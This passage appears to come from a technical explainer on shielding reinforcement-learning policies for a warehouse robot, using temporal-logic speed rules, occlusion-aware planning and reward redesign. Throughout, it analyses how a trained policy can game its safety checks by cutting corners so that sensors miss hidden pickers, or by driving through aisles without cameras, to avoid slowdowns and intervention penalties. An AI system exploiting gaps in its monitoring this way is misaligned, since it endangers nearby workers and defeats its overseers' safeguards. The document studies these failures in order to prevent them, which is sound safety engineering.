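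Some recent methods enforce STL formulas directly. In *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, Beirami and Islam (2026) shield a simulated F-16 whose airspeed must stay within a band during the last seconds of each manoeuvre. This requirement has no trigger, so the aircraft can't satisfy it by keeping a condition false. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026) enforce a robot's STL tasks throughout training, including visits to targets that move unpredictably.

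### What the guarantee leaves out

The warehouse shield reads m, so when a shelf hides the picker and m is 8, it predicts that nobody can be closer than 7.69 metres at the next check and lets the robot continue at 1.5 m/s. It reaches the same result at every check until the robot has passed her. The shield has worked correctly, because the rule holds for the signals it reads.

If she comes into view when the robot is 1.6 metres away, the reading drops from 8 to 1.6 in a tenth of a second, which is impossible under the model. In the game from *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, the robot wins automatically once the environment departs from the model, because a shield only has to work in environments that fit its model. Every action then leads to a winning position, so a shield built exactly this way would stop blocking anything. The shield guarantees only that if the model is right,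 the robot keeps the rule, and this conditional is vacuously true when the model is wrong.

An engineer should therefore add an instruction to stop whenever a reading contradicts the model. The shield of Thumm and colleagues would fall back on its last verified stop, but stopping from full speed takes 1.7 metres, and the shield verified that stop without accounting for the picker.

### Penalties for shield interventions

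A policy that relies on its shield tends to brake or swerve abruptly, so designers often penalise it whenever the shield steps in. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) describes two common penalties, a fixed amount for each correction and an amount that grows with the size of the correction. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the second kind, subtracting the distance between the proposed action and the one the shield allows:

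**new reward = reward − ‖proposed action − allowed action‖**

Suppose the action is a speed, and the policy proposes 1.5 m/s beside a detected picker while the shield limits the robot to 0.3 m/s. The policy incurs a penalty of 1.2 at every step. Passing somebody 1 metre from the path takes about 11.5 seconds at 0.3 m/s, so at ten steps a second the penalty totals nearly 140. The policy incurs no penalty if the sensors miss the picker.

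The policy can also avoid the penalty by braking before the shield has to. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) proves that, under certain conditions, the best policy is one that never needs an intervention. But a robot can avoid intervention either by braking in time or by passing undetected, and it gets more work done when it passes undetected.

The penalty strengthens this incentive while the policy is still bad at braking. In the earlier example, cutting a corner lowered the chance of detecting a picker from 90% to 70%, which was worth 3.6 metres of driving per run. If the penalty for each intervention equals the reward for 50 metres of driving, the tighter corner is worth another 10 metres per run. Once the policy brakes reliably by itself, this extra gain disappears, but by then the policy may have settled on the tighter route.

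Penalties are also hard to tune. In one simulated task, Thumm and colleagues found that a penalty of 0.01 per intervention had no effect on how often the shield intervened. With a penalty of 0.1, the agent learned to avoid the shield above all else, and its performance collapsed. They suggest a method that needs no penalty, in which the shield checks further ahead and substitutes another verified action before an emergency stop becomes necessary. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* describes another option, in which the proposed action receives the same reward as the action that replaced it. The policy then never learns to avoid unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on permanently. Under both options, the policy still has an incentive to avoid being slowed down.

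### Correcting the threshold for error and delay

If the sensor always detects people and its errors are small, a larger trigger distance is enough to protect them. Suppose m is never more than 0.2 metres too high and never more than 0.1 seconds old. The threshold follows from the worst case:

1. A person is exactly 2 metres away now, so the rule should apply.
2. The latest reading may be 0.1 seconds old. At a closing speed of 3.1 m/s, she could have been 0.31 metres farther away when the sensor took it.
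3. The sensor could have added 0.2 metres to that distance.
4. The reading could therefore be as high as 2 + 0.31 + 0.2 = 2.51 metres.

So whenever d is at most 2, m is at most 2.51, and a robot that keeps the following rule also keeps the original rule with d in place of m:

**always[0,60] ( m ≤ 2.51 → v ≤ 0.3 )**

The robot must already be slow when m reaches 2.51, so the threshold doesn't include braking distance. The robot has to start reacting at a reading of about 6.4 metres, which is the 6.24 metres plus the sensor error. If the robot's 0.4-second reaction time doesn't already include the sensor's delay, it has to start reacting at 6.75 metres.

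This adds a modest amount of time at low speed. A robot passing a picker 1 metre from its path at 0.25 m/s now has to stay slow for about 18 seconds instead of 14.

However, a single missed detection invalidates this calculation. If the picker is at 1 metre and m is 8, the error is 7 metres, and "d is at most 2" no longer implies "m is at most 2.51". Covering a missed person would require raising the threshold further, to 8 metres, and since m never exceeds 8, the robot would then have to drive at 0.3 m/s all the time.

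### Shields that allow for what the robot can't see

A shield can track every state the agent might be in, given its readings, instead of trusting a single reading. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) built shields of this kind in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*. These shields allow an action only if it is safe from every state the agent might be in. The engineer has to list every change that can happen, but doesn't need to know how likely each one is.

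Carr and colleagues tested this in six grid worlds. The table gives the average number of violations for one learning algorithm over 5,000 episodes.

| Setting | During learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

In one of these worlds, the agent sees only two squares around it and has to get past a faster robot. At one point the other robot could have been in so many places that the shield blocked two of the four directions. The agent then used a move to scan the whole grid, which narrowed down where the other robot could be. A warehouse robot with a similar shield could benefit from looking around a corner before turning it.

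The zeros in the table depend on the model listing everything that can happen, including sensor failures. In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025), a state stays in the set of possible states if the agent could have reached it and the latest reading has any chance of occurring there. So "nobody detected" removes the state in which a person is nearby only if the model gives the detector no chance of missing her. If the detector then does miss her, the shield lets the robot drive past.

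But the shield treats a one-in-a-million chance of a miss the same as an even chance. If the detector might miss anyone for any length of time, the shield can never rule out that a person is present, so the robot has to crawl everywhere. The engineer can assume a limit, such as no more than three misses in a row, but the guarantee then depends on that assumption. The calculation also grows exponentially with the number of states. The 2025 paper divides a large world into parts with a shield for each, and handles worlds about a hundred times larger than earlier methods could.

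In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) use recorded pairs of camera images and true states to make the perception system output a set of estimates. On new images of the same kind, this set contains the true state with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The shield allows only actions that are safe for every estimate in the set. In a case study of an aircraft steering along a taxiway, the aircraft was less likely to reach an unsafe state with this shield than with one that assumed perfect perception.

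The remaining risk can be large over a long run. Scarbro and colleagues prove that if the shield accepts a risk of λ at each step, the risk over n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. The proof assumes that the agent has perfect perception, starts safely and always has an allowed action. With ten checks a second and a λ of 0.1%, the bound for one minute is 45%, though the true risk may be much lower. The shield can also leave the agent with no allowed action, in which case Scarbro and colleagues suggest ending autonomous control.

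The 95% figure also depends on new images resembling the recorded ones. If training teaches the warehouse robot to take corners more tightly, its camera sees more people half hidden by shelves, and a figure from the old routes may no longer apply. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) is one example of continuing research on this problem.

### Treating "unknown" as "near"

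A simple repair for missing readings is to report them as "unknown" instead of 8 metres, and to use a logic whose values are true, false and unknown. In the standard version of this logic, "unknown or true" is true and "unknown or false" is unknown.

The rule means "not near, or slow". If the software can't tell whether anyone is near, the rule is true when the robot is slow and unknown when it is fast. A shield that requires "true" and doesn't accept "unknown" will therefore slow a fast robot down.

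A robot can keep moving through a few missing readings because a person can't cross the floor instantly. Braking for every missing reading would make it stop and start constantly. *OA-MPC* (Firoozi, Mir and colleagues, 2022) combines each new reading with what the last one implied. When there is no new reading, it assumes a person could be anywhere they could have reached since the last one. If the last reading showed nobody within 8 metres, and the robot must start braking at a reading of 6.4 metres, it can continue for about half a second without a new one. At ten readings a second, that covers five missing readings.

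The drawback is that the robot moves slowly during longer gaps. The rule can also still miss a person when a reading is wrong but looks valid. For example, when a shelf hides the picker, the scanner is working properly and the software finds nobody, so the trigger is false, not unknown. Training could make this worse, because unknown readings now slow the robot and false "clear" readings don't.

### Limiting speed by the distance to unseen floor

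To deal with the hidden picker, the software has to distinguish floor it has confirmed to be empty from floor it can't see. Planners for self-driving cars already do this. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) assumes that unseen space might contain a road user whose position and speed are unknown but within limits. A 2020 paper by Koschi and Althoff, cited in *Don't double it* (2026), uses both occlusions and traffic rules to predict how traffic participants will move.

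Firoozi and colleagues do this for robots in general. Their software finds the edge of a hidden area from a sudden jump in range between neighbouring laser beams. It models a pedestrian standing at that edge who could walk in any direction at up to a given top speed. The robot plans a path that avoids everywhere the pedestrian could reach and always ends in a stop. They still count the plan as safe if a pedestrian walks into the robot after it has stopped.

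For the warehouse, let u be the distance from the robot to the nearest place where a person could be, which is either a detected person or floor that the sensors haven't confirmed empty. The rule can then limit speed directly, with no "if":

**always[0,60] ( v ≤ L(u) )**

The limit L(u) is 0.3 m/s when u is 2 metres or less, since somebody might already be that close. Farther away, the robot needs enough room to slow down before she could be within 2 metres. Braking from v to 0.3 at 1 m/s² takes v − 0.3 seconds. In that time the robot travels (v² − 0.09)/2 metres, and a person walking towards it covers 1.6 × (v − 0.3). Adding 2 metres and setting the total equal to u gives:

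**L(u) = √(2u − 0.39) − 1.6**

| u | 2 m or less | 2.5 m | 3 m | 4 m | 5 m or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | 0.3 m/s | 0.55 m/s | 0.77 m/s | 1.16 m/s | 1.5 m/s (top speed) |

As before, the robot has to start reacting slightly earlier, and the engineer should subtract the allowance for sensor error and delay from u.

If every place the software marks as empty really is empty, u is never greater than d. A robot that satisfies this rule therefore also satisfies the original rule with the true distance.

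In the earlier example, a picker stands 1 metre inside a side aisle and the robot drives past 0.5 metres from the shelf ends. The table assumes accurate readings.

| Robot's position | u | d | m | Limit under the original rule | Limit under the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m before the shelf end | 5.0 m | 5.5 m | 8 m | none | 1.5 m/s |
| 1.9 m before | 2.0 m | 2.7 m | 8 m | none | 0.3 m/s |
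| 1.0 m before | 1.1 m | 2.0 m | 8 m | none | 0.3 m/s |
| 0.15 m before, as she comes into view | 0.5 m | 1.6 m | 1.6 m | 0.3 m/s | 0.3 m/s |

Under the original rule, the robot can arrive at the last row at 1.5 m/s, a speed from which it needs 1.7 metres to stop. Under the new rule, it slows to 0.3 m/s before she is within 2 metres, so it can stop in about 17 centimetres. m is still 8 metres for most of the approach, but that no longer keeps the robot from slowing down in time.

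The new rule also makes training favour paths farther from the shelf ends. The robot loses time near hidden floor, so it passes an opening about a second faster at 1.5 metres from the shelf ends than at 0.5. Firoozi and colleagues saw a similar effect in their planner, which took wider turns round blind corners in simulations and in tests on a small wheeled robot.

The simulations assumed that hidden pedestrians move at only 0.3 to 0.6 m/s. The robot kept farther away as the assumed speed rose, so it would need considerably more room to allow for a normal walking pace. The guarantee also fails if someone emerges faster than the assumed speed.

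The other loophole is that the software can wrongly mark floor as empty, because a person detector can miss somebody in plain view. It is safer to mark floor as empty only when a laser beam has passed across it, since a person blocks the beam whether or not the software recognises her. But a beam at waist height still passes over somebody crouching at a low shelf.

### Reading the trigger from a separate sensor

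A fixed overhead camera's view doesn't depend on the robot's route, unlike that of the robot's own sensors. In the earlier causal diagram, using one removes the path from route through line of sight to measured distance. The path through true distance remains, so the robot can still avoid triggering the speed limit by staying away from people.

The engineer can keep the robot's own sensor and apply the speed limit whenever either that sensor or the camera reports a person nearby. Suppose the camera misses 5% of people, independently of the robot's sensor. The chance that both miss the picker at the corner is 0.5% on the usual route and 1.5% on the tighter one. Cutting the corner then avoids a slowdown in one more run in 100, so the robot gains 0.18 metres per run instead of 3.6.

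Real sensors may not fail independently, since poor lighting or dark clothing could hide a person from both cameras. The two sensors' false alarms also add up, and a slow wireless link delays the readings. Each extra tenth of a second of delay adds 0.31 metres to the corrected threshold.

A policy can still exploit gaps in coverage. If the limiter treats an aisle without a camera as empty of people, the robot can save time by driving there. The software should count uncovered floor as unconfirmed unless the robot's own sensors have checked it.

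### Removing the reward for distance

These repairs limit what the robot can do, but the original reward is still higher when the reading is high. The engineer can change the safety reward to 0.3 − v when somebody is within 2 metres and the robot is moving faster than 0.3 m/s, and zero otherwise, so that it is never positive. As in the original score, the run is scored by its worst moment.

Obeying the rule near a person also earns zero, so the robot gains nothing by seeking people out.

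With m in this formula, the hidden picker still costs the robot nothing. In simulation the engineer can use d instead, which gives these totals with the same task reward as before:

| Run | Task reward | Safety reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives at 1.5 m/s in an empty aisle | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Brakes for a detected picker, then drives on | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Stands beside a detected picker for the whole minute | 0 | 0 | 0 |
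| Drives at 1.5 m/s past a hidden picker | 1 | −1.2 | −0.2 |

The run with the hidden picker now ranks last. At the corner, the usual route scores 0.70 on average and the tighter one 0.50, so training favours the route on which the robot detects more people. The engineer can treat shield interventions the same way, by penalising the policy whenever a second shield that reads d would have intervened.

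The policy may take longer to learn because the reward doesn't change until the robot is within 2 metres of somebody, although the robot needs to start braking at about 6 metres. The late turn and the chase also earn zero, so the engineer still needs other rules to prevent them. The reward only shapes the policy during training. If real sensors have blind spots that the simulator lacks, the policy has had no reason to avoid them, so the robot still needs a shield.

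### How much slower the robot becomes

The published results are fairly encouraging about whether a robot can slow down for people who may not exist and still be fast enough to be useful. Beirami and Islam report near-baseline performance with their shield. In one of the grid worlds of Carr and colleagues, an agent choosing actions at random crashed after about 12 steps on average, but with a shield it reached the goal in about 47. The planner of Firoozi and colleagues took 37 milliseconds per calculation on average, compared with 23 for one that ignored hidden people. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* reports that its planner prevented every collision in three intersection scenarios while still moving "fast enough".

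The new limit makes the warehouse robot much slower among shelves, where there is a blind corner every few metres. The figures above don't measure this delay. As the robot approaches an opening 0.5 metres from the shelf ends, it takes about 3.8 seconds to slow down and then creeps for another 6.5. Once it is level with the shelf end, it can see that the side aisle is empty and speed up. Each empty opening adds about 7.5 seconds compared with driving straight past, so a 90-metre trip with nine openings takes 127 seconds instead of 60.

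This assumes that the robot can ignore an opening it has just checked, because anyone arriving later would be behind the robot, which drives away almost as fast as she walks. The software therefore has to keep a record of which parts of the floor it has confirmed are clear. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* suggests tracking hidden areas in this way to narrow down where somebody could be.

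Requiring the robot to always be able to stop before contact would be stricter, but worse here. A person walks 0.64 metres during the robot's reaction time, so a robot 0.5 metres from a blind corner couldn't move. It would have to take a wider path, if the aisle had room for one.

Cameras over the openings can recover most of the lost time. If they show in time that eight of the nine side aisles are empty, the robot slows for only one, and the trip takes about 68 seconds.
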